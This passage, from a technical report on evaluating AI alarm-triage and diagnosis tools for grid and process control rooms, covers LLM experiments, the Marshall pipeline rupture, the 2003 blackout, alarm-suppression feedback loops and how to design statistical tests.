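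The scoring was lenient, however. An episode counted as correct if any of the model's diagnoses matched, and some scenarios had two acceptable labels. Picking one of the 12 labels at random on each of 12 calls would produce a correct diagnosis at least once in 65 per cent of episodes with one acceptable label, and in 89 per cent of those with two. Alhazmi states that accuracy was consistently lower when only the final diagnosis counted. The first diagnosis matters too, because it may determine where the operator looks.

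The 15 episodes also varied little. Four of the five safety-critical scenarios involved the same feed composition imbalance, one of them with a second disturbance. A program that always output "feed composition upset" would have scored at least 9 out of 15, and 12 if that label counted as correct in the combined scenario. The rule table is a weak baseline as well, since Alhazmi wrote it to respond to alarms, not to diagnose their causes. A conventional diagnostic program would be a fairer comparison.

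All four configurations tended to act when they should have waited, intervening in 42 of the 60 episodes that required no intervention. Only one of those interventions had serious consequences. GLM-5.2 mistook a disturbance that would have corrected itself for a compound fault and made a series of changes that drained a vessel until the plant shut down. A tool that only advised operators would not have caused that shutdown directly, but if it gave unnecessary advice in 70 per cent of harmless episodes, operators would have a new kind of nuisance alarm to deal with.

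The checking program did not prevent this failure because it examined one action at a time, and each action was acceptable on its own. Alhazmi also reran Sonnet 5 at high effort without any checks, and it again kept the plant within limits in all 39 episodes. So the checks weren't responsible for the good results, but the test provides little evidence of how they would perform with a model that often proposed dangerous actions.

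Another failure came from the summary given to the model. In one scenario, the model was told to reduce a product component from 54 to 40 per cent. The summary listed the target beside the measurement but omitted the difference, which the model could have calculated. In all three runs the model did nothing, and the product settled 13.6 percentage points from its target. Once Alhazmi added the difference to the summary, the gap shrank to 0.2 points. For an alarm tool, this means that the wording of the summary can determine which problems receive attention, even when every measurement is present.

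Alhazmi did not compare the model with human operators, so the experiment can't show whether the model recognised the upsets sooner than an operator would have, or whether its explanations would have helped an operator.

### OperAItor's 20 fault scenarios

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) looked more closely at how to check a proposed action. Its simulated plant makes acetone and has 22 alarms, standby pumps and 11 automatic safety functions that the language model cannot override. Each of the 20 scenarios contains one to three faults, such as a failed pump, a leaking drum or a biased pressure sensor. Without intervention, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20.

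A statistical monitor looks for abnormal measurements. OperAItor then ranks possible faults, retrieves related equipment and permitted actions from a knowledge graph, and asks a language model for a plan of up to three commands. Vyas and Mercangöz tried five ways of checking those plans. The table gives the number of plant stops in the main comparison, which used a rule-based program for the diagnosis:

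| Check before the plan takes effect | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid command format and range only | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Review by a second call to the same model | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| 30-minute simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules on evidence, hazards, authority and procedure | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| The same rules plus a simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

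Most of the improvement over 18 stops came before any extra checks were added. For the three larger models, the differences between checks are too small to mean much, because Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once per scenario. The smallest model, Llama, gained the most from the rules. With the rules, it started standby pumps that it had otherwise left off, possibly because the required form and the feedback on rejected plans guided it to a usable command. A second opinion from the same model did not help Llama, and may repeat the first call's mistakes.

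In an earlier set of runs, GPT-5 nano could intervene every five minutes. When a drum was leaking, the model, without the simulation check, lowered the drum's target level, which made the controls draw out more liquid. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes if nobody had acted. With the simulation check, the system reduced production and the demand on the drum, and the plant kept running until the leak ended.

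OperAItor's results look worse than Alhazmi's, but the two tests differ in difficulty. Alhazmi included only safety-critical episodes that the engineered controller could survive. In four of OperAItor's scenarios, the plant lost condenser cooling, and a search found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within safe limits. The right advice in those cases may be to call for help or shut down in an orderly way. OperAItor also used much smaller models, which are closer to what a utility could run on its own computers.

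Its diagnosis test was stricter in one respect, because it scored the first-ranked cause at the moment the monitor confirmed a fault. The rule-based program ranked a true fault first in 14 of 20 scenarios, GPT-5 nano in 15 and the larger GPT-5 mini in 18. All three ranked a true fault in their top three in every scenario. GPT-5 nano led a decent rule-based program by only one scenario, a far narrower margin than Alhazmi's 15 to 2.

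Extra information did not reliably improve the choice of action either. In a small follow-up on six scenarios that had gone badly, Vyas and Mercangöz added operating manuals and process descriptions to the prompt. In several trials, the models still proposed sending more liquid out of a drum that was already draining. The missing difference in Alhazmi's work was easy to fix by adding a number, but these prompts already contained the relevant facts.

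Speed is the largest gap between these results and a working control room. The simulated plant was paused while the models and checks ran. With the simulation check, Mistral took an average of 405 seconds per decision on local hardware. After one pump failed, the plant would have stopped in about 414 seconds. In real time, an average decision would have left about nine seconds to start the standby pump, even if the monitor had detected the fault instantly. GPT-5 nano took about 8 seconds without an extra check and 28 with the rules, but it ran as an online service.

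### Commercial alarm agents

Vendors already sell language models for this kind of work. OpenNMS, which makes software for monitoring computer networks, has added them to a program that groups related alarms, and claims that the combination reduces the average time to repair a fault. Its announcement gives the example of a single degraded fibre that sets off five alarms. The example explains the product well, but supporting the claim would require comparing repair times for similar faults with and without the language model.

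Survalent offers its *Themis Alarms and Events Agent* as an add-on to its control-room software for utilities. A product called an "agent" might search the alarm history, diagnose live events or propose commands, and a utility needs different evidence for each. Before buying any such tool, the utility could ask the vendor to run it on recorded events from the utility's own grid, count only the first answer, include the response time, and compare the results with those from sorting by priority and from a simple rule table.

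## How a critical alarm gets hidden

A triage tool can hide a critical alarm even when its code works as designed. The cause may be the operator responses it learned from, an outdated map of the network, or a data feed that failed unnoticed. Two well-documented accidents that did not involve AI show how such failures develop. After an oil pipeline ruptured at Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, trained staff explained away true alarms for 17 hours. In the North American blackout of August 2003, ordinary alarm software stopped working, and operators took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well.

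### The Marshall rupture, 2010

Line 6B carried crude oil across Michigan, and its owner, Enbridge, ran it from a control room in Edmonton, Canada. Leak-detection software compared the flow it expected with the flow that meters measured, and raised an alarm when too much oil was missing. An analyst then judged the cause. On 25 July 2010, as an operator was shutting the line down for a planned ten-hour stop, the pipe split open. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) gives this sequence, in Michigan time:

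| Time | What reached the control room | How staff explained it |
|---|---|---|
| 17:58 | Alarms for invalid pressure, low suction pressure and the automatic shutdown of the Marshall pump station | Effects of the planned shutdown |
| By 18:03 | A severe leak alarm, another low-pressure alarm and six more for invalid pressure | Column separation |
| 04:12 to 04:57 | Repeated leak alarms during the first restart, with almost no pressure beyond Marshall | Column separation |
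| 07:36 to 07:42 | Many more leak alarms during the second restart, again with almost no pressure | Column separation |
| 10:16 | A shift lead asks whether to send someone to walk the line | A regional manager suspects a computer or instrument fault |
| 11:17 | A gas utility worker phones to report oil in a creek | Staff accept that the line has ruptured |

Column separation is a pocket of vapour in a stretch of pipe that oil does not completely fill. The explanation was hard to disprove because oil pouring out of a rupture also leaves a void, and the software shows both the same way. Enbridge's procedure treated the leak software as unreliable whenever it showed column separation, so a large enough leak could lead staff to dismiss the alarm it had triggered.

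Staff had other evidence of a leak. Late in the first restart, oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons in the hour since the restart began. Enbridge's procedures required staff to treat a difference of more than 10 per cent as a leak. The operator told a colleague that either the line had drained during the stop "or else I'm leaking. One of the two." The company also had a ten-minute limit on running a line in unexplained conditions, but the shift lead relied on a draft procedure that allowed longer. Enbridge had adopted the limit after a 1991 spill in Minnesota, when staff in the same control room blamed column separation and instrument error and pumped oil into a broken pipe for more than an hour.

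During the two restarts, staff pumped about 683,000 gallons of oil into the ruptured line, so the delay accounted for about 81 per cent of the 843,000 gallons that escaped. The cleanup had cost more than $767 million when the NTSB published its findings, though it is impossible to say how much of that was due to the delay. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and nobody died.

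### What a model could have learned from Marshall

Every alarm in the table was on the operator's screen, so a tool that only kept alarms visible would have changed little. The accident is more useful as an example of bad training data. The analysis below is an inference about a hypothetical model, not a finding of the investigation.

Leak alarms on Line 6B's system clear after any shutdown because the oil stops flowing. A model trained on operator responses in the line's records up to the morning of 26 July would class the first leak alarm as a harmless side effect of a shutdown, because it cleared within minutes and nobody took any new step in response. Two of the first three alarms also cleared within five seconds and then came back, which a filter for chattering alarms could easily attribute to a bad sensor.

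The records of the first restart would have been worse to learn from. After the leak alarms began, the operator started a larger pump and then several more, so a program that mines sequences of actions could have learned to answer a leak alarm by pumping harder. Checking whether the alarm came back within 30 minutes, as Tamascelli and colleagues did at the ammonia plant, would not have caught the error, because the next leak alarm came ten hours later. The check would have worked if it had counted only the time when the line was running, since the alarm returned within eight minutes of the restart.

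The developer could have corrected all these labels after the gas utility worker phoned, but that depended on an outsider noticing the oil. If a smaller leak in a remote place had gone undiscovered, the "harmless" labels would have stayed in the training data.

Leak alarms are especially likely to be labelled this way because most of them are false. Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety expert quoted in Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline—Twice*, puts the share at 99 in 100.

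Enbridge's written procedures already included a safeguard against this. They listed several signs of a leak, including an active leak alarm, a sudden pressure drop, and a pump station shutting itself down as pressure fell. Three or more signs together required an immediate shutdown and emergency calls to field staff. The alarms in the first five minutes appear to have met that threshold. Ordinary software outside the model could count these signs and keep the alarms on screen as a possible leak, whatever the model had learned about each alarm.

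### The retraining loop

A model that has learned to hide an alarm can reinforce that behavior through its own training data. Operators don't respond to an alarm that isn't displayed, so the log shows no response. When the model is retrained on that log, the missing response counts as further evidence that the alarm is unimportant.

A hypothetical transformer alarm sounds 100 times a year and needs a response 20 times. In the first year, operators are busy and respond only 12 times. The tool scores each alarm by the share of its past soundings that operators responded to, hides any alarm that scores below 15 per cent, and retrains each year on all the data so far.

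| Year | Needed a response | Shown to operators | Responses in the log | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 100 | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| 2 | 20 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 6% (12 of 200) |
| 3 | 20 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 4% (12 of 300) |

The transformer is as likely to need attention in year 3 as in year 1. If operators had responded all 20 times in the first year, the alarm would have scored 20 per cent and stayed visible. Instead, a temporary lapse by busy operators has become permanent, and the tool's score looks better supported every year.

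A milder form of this is called the selective-labels problem. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that a model retrained only on accepted cases can end up arbitrarily far from the solution that full data would give, even if its decisions don't change how people behave. Alarm logs are riskier than the bank's records, which leave the unknown outcome blank, because a careless developer treats the missing response to a hidden alarm as a sign that the alarm needed no action.

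This problem shows up as a score that keeps falling after the tool begins to hide the alarm, while maintenance records or measurements show no improvement in the equipment. The first safeguard is to record whether each alarm was displayed and to treat hidden alarms as unknown when retraining. In the example, this would hold the score at 12 per cent but would not correct the original mistake.

Correcting it requires someone to look at hidden alarms. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026), which deals with the same loop in other AI systems, recommends checking a random sample of suppressed items at a known rate that does not depend on the model's scores. Each result then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

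estimated number needing a response = Σ 1/eᵢ

The sum runs over the checked alarms that needed a response, and eᵢ is alarm i's chance of being checked. If reviewers check one hidden transformer alarm in ten, on average they will check ten a year and find two that needed a response. Each counts as 1/0.1 = 10, so the estimate is 20, the true figure.

The result varies widely from year to year. If one hidden alarm in five needed a response, ten random checks would have an 11 per cent chance of finding none of them (0.8¹⁰). If only one in 100 did, ten checks would find none about 90 per cent of the time. Random checks can expose a common mistake but give little protection against a rare and catastrophic one, so the list of protected alarms is still needed. Reviewers should also judge each alarm by measurements and later repairs, because checking only whether an operator responded would put the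 same error back into the data.

Security centres, where analysts screen alerts about possible cyberattacks, have not solved this problem either. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no formal, auditable way to feed outcomes back into alert filters without causing "suppression drift".

### Rare and new events

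A model still produces a score for an event it has seldom seen, even though it has little or no evidence about it. In cyber-security, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a small language model on attack alerts, including some types that the researchers had left out of its training. The model wrongly closed 36 per cent of the unfamiliar attack alerts, compared with 11 per cent of the familiar ones. It output a confidence of 0.9 every time, so a rule that sent low-confidence answers to a person would have caught none of these errors. The figures don't transfer to a control room, but a utility can run the same test by leaving one kind of fault out of the training data.

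The sign of trouble is therefore easier to find in the training data than in the model's output. A separate program can count how often the alarm has occurred before under similar conditions. If it was harmless all n times, and the cases were independent, the highest rate of serious cases still consistent with that record (at 95 per cent confidence) is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Twenty harmless cases in a row are consistent with a serious rate of up to 14 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 harmless cases, or nearly six years of an alarm that sounds once a week. Staff had attributed three earlier leak alarms on Line 6B to column separation, and three harmless cases are consistent with a serious rate of up to 63 per cent. The NTSB also found that the vapour in those cases had appeared at a terminal far downstream, not near Marshall. A model that used only the alarm's name and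 pipeline section would have missed this difference.

The safeguard is to show any alarm that has too few cases, however confident the model is. Repeated soundings during one chattering episode should count as a single case.

### A second fault filed under the first

Tools that group alarms usually do so by how close the alarms are in time and on the network, so they may group a second fault's alarms with those from a nearby fault a few minutes earlier. The rupture at Marshall came in the final minute of a planned shutdown, when staff expected odd pressures, and they attributed its alarms to the shutdown. A tool that suppressed expected shutdown alarms could have hidden them for the same reason.

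The risk grows if each new alarm keeps the group open longer. Suppose a group closes after five minutes without an alarm. In a storm that sets off an alarm every four minutes, the group never closes, and by evening "line fault" may contain six unrelated faults. The risk can grow further if the operator has acknowledged the heading, because the tool may then add later alarms to the group without sounding the horn.

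An alarm group that keeps growing after the first fault should have settled may be hiding a second problem. A measurement that the first fault cannot explain is stronger evidence. If a power-flow calculation predicts that the line fault will load the parallel line to 112 per cent of its rating, and the meter shows 130 per cent, something else has probably happened. The tool should add an alarm to a group only if the first fault explains it, and should sound the horn again when an alarm of a new kind or a higher priority joins the group.

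### Events with few alarms

Many tools activate when the alarm count rises. The Marshall rupture produced at least 11 alarms in its first five minutes, which barely counts as a flood. Most were repeats of the same two types. AEMO's June 2023 incident caused no marked rise in alarms. A tool that ranks events by alarm count would put a serious leak below a chattering sensor.

This failure shows up as a disturbance in the measurements or the incident log for which the tool reported no event. Developers can guard against it by letting a single alarm of certain types open an event, and by monitoring a few physical balances directly, such as the oil entering a pipeline against the oil leaving it. At Marshall, that comparison was more informative than the alarms.

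### The alarm failure of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped receiving any alarms. *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, reports that the alarm software stalled while processing an alarm shortly after 14:14, and new data piled up behind it. The software had no way to alert operators that it had failed. SCADA readings continued to arrive and operators could still send commands, so the system appeared to be working.

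At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm software failed. A backup took over with the program still stalled, and it failed 13 minutes later. Both servers automatically paged the computer staff, who did not tell the operators. The staff restarted the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running. Nobody checked with the control room, where the alarms were still frozen.

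Three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. None was carrying more than its emergency rating. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and FirstEnergy's operators received no alarm for any of the three disconnections.

AEP, a neighbouring utility, phoned FirstEnergy at 14:32 about a shared line that had briefly tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had seen no alarm and did not pursue it. AEP called again at 15:19, with confirmation from equipment at its own substation, and the operator replied that without any alarms he saw no problem. A minute later AEP decided to treat its substation data as a "fluke", doubting instruments that worked because FirstEnergy's broken alarm system had shown nothing.

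The operators had few other ways to spot the failure. They had no wall map of the grid. Their paper charts kept scrolling, but the pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading, and nobody appears to have noticed. The operators also told one another little of what they heard from callers. At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm, an operator finally told the computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating.

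By about 15:46, cutting at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron may have been the only way left to prevent the blackout, and the task force thinks even that might have been too late. Another major line failed at 16:06, and the outage spread out of control. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* reported that it left 50 million people without power.

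An alarm for the first lost line would have given the operators about 40 minutes before 15:46. They might not have used the time well, because they had no simulator training for emergencies. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the industry's reliability council, warns against naming the failed alarm processor as the cause and traces the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. FirstEnergy had run its control system without an alarm to tell operators when the alarm system failed, and had let trees grow into its lines.

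### Noticing that a tool has stopped

A triage tool makes this kind of failure harder to notice because it is supposed to make the control room quieter. If alarms arrive at random at an average of two every ten minutes, the chance of a silent half-hour is e⁻⁶, or about 1 in 400, and an operator might well wonder what was wrong. If the tool hides 90 per cent of them, the chance rises to e⁻⁰·⁶, or about 55 per cent, so a silent half-hour is ordinary. Real alarms come in bursts, which makes long gaps even more common.

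*AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a cloud-computing tool that cut one gaming platform's alerts from 300,000 a day to about 15,000. Its summary module produces no output when it finds that no engineer needs to step in. Unless the display also shows that the module is running, engineers cannot tell whether it has reached that result or crashed. They also cannot assume that the filter passes every critical alert. Its F1 score for critical alerts, a combined measure of precision and recall, is 0.92, which is consistent with recall as low as 85 per cent.

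FirstEnergy's restart showed that checking whether the program is running is not enough. A better guard is to send a test alarm through the system from the field end every minute and check that it reaches the operator's display. A simple timer outside the tool checks for each test alarm, and if two in a row fail to arrive, it sounds a horn and switches the display to the raw alarm list. A similar check can catch frozen data. Most real measurements vary slightly, so a line load that stays the same to the last decimal for ten minutes is suspect. The horn matters because, as *Managing the unexpected* (2025) points out, operators disengaged by automation suddenly become critical when it fails.

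People also turn off alarms or monitoring tools and forget to turn them back on. On the day of the blackout, an analyst at MISO, the regional coordinator that oversaw FirstEnergy's part of the grid, disabled the automatic runs of a monitoring program while he fixed a fault, then went to lunch without re-enabling them. A Fermilab operator told Hill and colleagues about bypassing an alarm and remembering it only when the accelerator began to behave oddly. Any manual "off" setting should expire automatically, as a shelved alarm does.

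### Stale maps and outage data

The program at MISO was a state estimator, which combines measurements with a map of the network to estimate the condition of the grid. It had failed because the map still showed a disconnected line as in service. After staff corrected that, a second line tripped in a neighbouring area, and the map was wrong again. When an engineer asked about the second line, an operator mistakenly told him it was in service. About 20 minutes later, after phoning the neighbouring coordinator, MISO learned that the line was out.

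Another MISO tool checked what would happen if particular lines failed. After 15:05 its model still showed FirstEnergy's first lost line in service, so it predicted that losing the second would cause no overload. The second line failed at 15:32 and caused an overload. A triage tool using the same outdated model could have ranked an early warning as unimportant for reasons that looked sound.

Stale data can also strengthen a wrong explanation. At Marshall, closed valves had cut off some pressure sensors from the flowing oil, and nobody had updated the leak software to reflect this. The analyst realised this during the first restart and thought it might have produced extra indications of column separation.

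An out-of-date outage schedule can hide a critical alarm. If a crew finishes at noon but the schedule runs until 17:00, a tool may dismiss an alarm from a real fault at 14:00 as maintenance. The maintenance exemption should end when the equipment returns to service, regardless of the schedule.

Wrong map data often conflicts with the measurements. Suppose the map shows a substation with one line bringing power in, two taking it out and a third disconnected. If 200 megawatts enter and only 140 leave through the two live lines, either a meter is wrong or the third line is carrying the other 60. The tool should stop hiding alarms from that area until someone resolves the conflict, and should display the age of each switch position it relies on. False or hostile input can trigger any of the failures in this section, so wherever possible the checks should use a different data source from the one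 the tool uses.

### Summaries that leave out the deciding fact

A tool can keep every alarm and still fail if its summary leaves out a critical fact. If a language model receives only the first 30 of 40 alarms and the overload is the 31st, its summary cannot mention the overload. Shortening an alarm message may also remove a word such as "rising". In Alhazmi's simulated plant, the missing fact was the difference between two values, which the model could have calculated.

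Staff also omit things when they summarise. At the shift change two hours after the Marshall rupture, the new operator learned about the planned restart and the closed pump station upstream, but not about the alarms during the shutdown. The new shift lead did not hear about the leak alarm either. Enbridge's procedure covered what to pass on but did not require a written record. The next shift therefore expected a difficult start when it restarted the line and had no reason to expect a leak.

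Operators can also receive critical information in a form they don't recognise. MISO received a signal when FirstEnergy's first line disconnected at 15:05, but its screens showed this as a change in breaker positions. To learn that a major line was out, an operator had to look up which line the breakers belonged to, and clicking on the alarm did not show this. MISO discovered the loss that evening while reviewing the breaker log.

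If a model summarizes 40 alarms but accounts for only 30, the display should report that ten are missing and give the highest priority among them. Ordinary code should copy protected alarms into the summary word for word, with the name of the affected line or vessel, so that they appear even if the model omits them. Developers can also test the model by running past events through it twice, with and without the fact that should decide the answer. If the model gives the same answer both times, it wasn't using that fact.

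## Testing on recorded and simulated events

Developers can deliberately cause most of these failures before operators depend on the tool. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to software that learns by trial and error, gives a typical order of tests: held-out scenarios, stress tests in a simulator, replay, shadow mode and then a limited release. For an alarm tool, it makes sense to run replay before the simulator tests, because the site already has the logs and a tool that fails on last year's storms isn't ready for harder simulated events.

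### Replaying whole floods

Keeping each event's alarms together and testing on a later period prevents most leakage, but developers also need a period between training and testing to choose the threshold at which the tool hides an alarm. They might train on records from 2023 to 2025, choose the threshold on January to March 2026 and test on April to September. If they choose it on the test records, as Tamascelli and colleagues did at the ammonia plant, the results will overstate how well the tool works.

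*Sparse Incident-Cluster Learning for 12-hour Port Flood Pre-warning in Digital-Twin Analytics* (2026), a study of flood warnings for ports, excludes from its main results any threshold found by scanning the test data. Its replay releases readings in time order, so the model never has later readings from the test, and it scores whole warning episodes instead of separate rows. But not all the test data came after the training data, so the model could have learned from events later than those it was tested on. Splitting control-room data this way would hide the effect of a change such as new relays with new alarm names.

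A replay should send the recorded alarms to the tool at their original speed. A tool that processes alarms one at a time, taking eight seconds each, would need 20 minutes to handle 150 alarms that arrived in ten minutes, so the last alarm would appear about ten minutes late. A test that pauses the clock while the tool works would not show this delay. The replay should also include the quiet hours around each flood and any alarms that existing filters hid at the time.

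A replay can show when an alarm would have reached the screen. However carefully it is set up, it can't show what would have happened without that alarm, because the recording includes what the operators did. If they relieved an overload at 10:04, the line's load falls at 10:04 in every replay, even if the tool hid the alarm that prompted them to act.

### Injecting faults in a simulator

Serious events are rare in any site's logs, and nobody can cause them on a working plant to get more data. Manca and Fay (2024), in *Convolutional kernel-based classification of industrial alarm floods*, give this and companies' reluctance to share their records as reasons for using simulation. Their public dataset contains 300 abnormal situations and 7,343 alarms from 100 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant that Alhazmi also used.

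Manca and Fay used it to test software that matches a new alarm flood to a known kind. They sorted the floods into 14 kinds and ran the test 14 times, each time removing one kind from the training data to see whether the software would recognise it as new. None of the methods they compared separated known from new floods perfectly. At its best setting, their own method averaged 94.7 per cent across the two tasks of classifying known floods and flagging new ones. However, they found that setting by trying 1,000 thresholds on the test data, so a site's results may be closer to the average over all the thresholds, which was 87.9 per cent.

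Pairs of faults need a separate test because a tool may treat the second fault as part of the first. The developer runs each fault alone and notes which critical alarms the tool shows, then runs the two together, with the second starting one, five or 20 minutes after the first. The tool should still show each of those alarms if the simulated plant raises it in the paired run. Twenty faults make 190 pairs, and testing both orders and all three gaps takes 1,140 runs. A computer can do these runs unattended, but somebody has to check the failures, so a site may prefer to start with pairs of faults that share a substation or a pipe.

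The next step is to test the tool with faulty data during an alarm flood. Developers can cut a feed, delay it by two minutes, freeze the breaker positions or load yesterday's outage schedule. They can also stop the tool and check that the display switches to the raw alarm list.

Wrong data deserves more attention than missing data. *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu, 2026) reports a test of both on a model that filters heart alarms in intensive care. Removing the blood-pressure signal lowered the model's score by 1.3 points out of 100. Replacing the signal with random noise, while still marking it as present, lowered the score by 5.0. This was a single run, but the result makes sense, since a model can learn to do without a signal that is marked as absent. A frozen SCADA reading is more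 like the noise, because it still looks valid.

A simulator contains only the behaviour that its developers built into it. Vyas and Mercangöz checked the language model's commands with a simulation that matched the simulated plant exactly. This let them compare the checks fairly, but it also removed the errors the simulation would make on a real plant with a sticking valve or a fouled heat exchanger. Manca and Fay's dataset uses deadbands and filters to remove all chattering alarms, which few control rooms achieve. If a tool hides a critical alarm in the simulator, that is good evidence of a flaw, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the tool is safe.

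Developers can compare methods on public datasets, including *Nuclear Power Plant Alarm Dataset* (Manca, 2024), which contains simulated reactor alarms. For an acceptance test, a site should run simulated measurements through its own setpoints and delays, because these determine which alarms sound and in what order.

### Shadow mode

Shadow mode exposes problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as a recently renamed breaker. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to robot software, first in isolation and then in shadow mode. Isolated tests caught 60 per cent of the detected faults, and shadow mode caught the other 40 per cent. One type of fault, unstable retrying, appeared only under live timing. These percentages don't measure how many faults both stages missed.

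A test on live data also rules out leakage, since the outcomes have not happened yet. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that predicts who will become homeless. In September 2022 the model listed 100 people, while officials kept allocating rental assistance as usual. Over the following year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, close to the 20 per cent expected from earlier tests. That confirms the model's precision, but the list alone can't show how many people the model missed.

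An alarm trial will have the same gap unless somebody reviews the alarms the tool would have hidden. The best time to do this is during shadow mode, when operators still see every alarm and the log records any response. Shadow mode is less useful for measuring recall on serious events, because a site with 20 critical events a year would have about five in a three-month trial.

### What to measure

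A site should settle its measures before the first test, or it will be tempted to quote whichever number came out best.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Recall per critical event | Critical events whose deciding alarm was in view in time, divided by all critical events |
| Time until visible | From the moment SCADA raises the alarm until it is on the operator's first screen |
| Alarms removed | Alarms kept off the display, divided by all alarms |
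| Precision | Displayed alarms that needed a response, divided by all displayed alarms |

In the line fault, the test should treat the overload as a separate critical event because it needs its own response, even if the tool shows the relay alarm. Someone who knows the grid should write down the deciding alarm for each event before seeing the tool's output.

An alarm that appears too late for a response counts as missed. The operator had six minutes to begin relieving the overload. If the tool shows the alarm after seven minutes, a simple comparison of lists will score it as a success, although the line may trip before the operator can help. Showing it after five minutes and 50 seconds leaves only ten seconds to notice the alarm and work out what to do. If operators usually need two minutes for that, the test should count any alarm shown after four minutes as missed.

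Developers should report the longest delays as well as the average, because an average can obscure a long delay. If nine critical alarms appear after five seconds and a tenth after eight minutes, the average is only about 53 seconds.

### A storm hour with 1,000 alarms

Suppose a storm brings 1,000 alarms in an hour, 10 of them critical, and the tool hides 2 per cent of critical alarms. The chance that it shows all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or 82 per cent, so the chance that it hides at least one is 18 per cent. Over fifty such hours, the utility should expect the tool to hide ten of 500 critical alarms. If the tool removes 900 alarms in each of those hours, its vendor could report a 90 per cent reduction despite the hidden critical alarms.

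The 18 per cent figure assumes that the misses are independent, meaning that hiding one critical alarm makes the tool no more likely to hide another. That is often untrue. If all ten alarms come from one area and the tool has an outdated map of it, the tool may get all ten wrong for the same reason. The table compares independent misses with the opposite extreme, in which the tool either shows all ten alarms or hides all ten:

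| | Independent misses | All ten together |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hiding at least one in an hour | 18% | 2% |
| Expected misses in 50 hours | 10 | 10 |
| Average number of hours, out of 50, with a miss | 9 | 1 |
| Critical alarms hidden in such an hour | usually 1 | 10 |

The expected total is the same because it doesn't depend on whether the misses are independent, but the consequences differ greatly. An operator who lacks one alarm may infer the problem from the other nine, but has little information to work from if all ten are missing. A real tool's results will fall somewhere between the two columns, and the average miss rate alone doesn't show where.

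Testers should also measure the miss rate during storms. If the tool misses 2 per cent of critical alarms over a whole year but 5 per cent in storms, the chance of hiding at least one in a storm hour with ten critical alarms is 40 per cent, compared with 18 per cent at the yearly rate, assuming misses are independent.

### How many events a test needs

A tool that catches every critical event in a small test may still have a high miss rate. If it catches all n independent events, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the same formula used earlier for runs of harmless alarms.

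| Events in the test, all caught | Miss rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

AEMO's test set had 16 event alarms, so a perfect score could not have ruled out a miss rate of about 17 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 299 independent events with no misses, or about 473 with one miss. A site with 20 critical events a year would need 15 years to collect 299.

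Near-copies of an event don't fill the gap as well as independent events would. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes a language-model tool that diagnoses and repairs grid failures, tested on 39 scenarios. These are 13 set-ups, each repeated on three standard test networks, and one set-up is a normal network with no fault. If the 36 faulty cases were all independent, a perfect result on them would still allow a miss rate of up to 8 per cent. If the three versions of each fault are so alike that the tool catches all three or none, there are effectively only 12 cases, and the limit rises to 22 per cent. Similarly, running ten simulated faults 30 times each with different noise doesn't produce 300 independent events.

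Even a proven miss rate of 1 per cent leaves about a 10 per cent chance of hiding a critical alarm during the storm hour. That risk would be hard to defend, so the protected-alarm list keeps known critical alarms out of the model's control.

### Comparing the tool with simpler methods

The test should run the same events through the site's existing priority order, a short set of fixed rules and a repaired alarm system. Each method should get the same display space, such as the 30 lines of the first screen, because any method can raise its recall by showing more alarms.

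Using the repaired system as the baseline matters most when a vendor quotes a reduction. If deadbands and state-based rules would cut the storm hour from 1,000 alarms to 400, and the tool then cuts it to 100, the total reduction from the original list is 900 alarms. The tool itself removes only 300 of these, and the risk of hiding something critical has to be weighed against those 300.

Manca and Fay's comparison shows that results can depend on when in a flood the methods are tested. With complete floods, their method correctly classified a median of 100 per cent of known floods, compared with 92 per cent for a much simpler method that mainly compares which alarms have sounded and ignores their order. In the first ten minutes, when an operator most needs help, both methods scored between 63 and 66 per cent.

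Small differences between methods may also be luck. Suppose that in a test of 60 events, the tool catches four that the priority order misses, and misses one that the priority order catches. If the two were equally good, each of those five disagreements would be equally likely to favour either method, and at least four would favour the tool 19 per cent of the time, which is too often for this result to justify buying it.

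### Repeating runs and retesting after changes

A language model's answers can vary, so each event needs more than one run. If a model leaves the overload out of its summary in one run out of ten, a single run has a 90 per cent chance of not revealing the problem. It takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent. That many runs may be practical only for critical events, and for these it is safest to record a miss if any run hides the deciding alarm. Repeated runs show how consistent the model is on one event, but they don't count as additional events.

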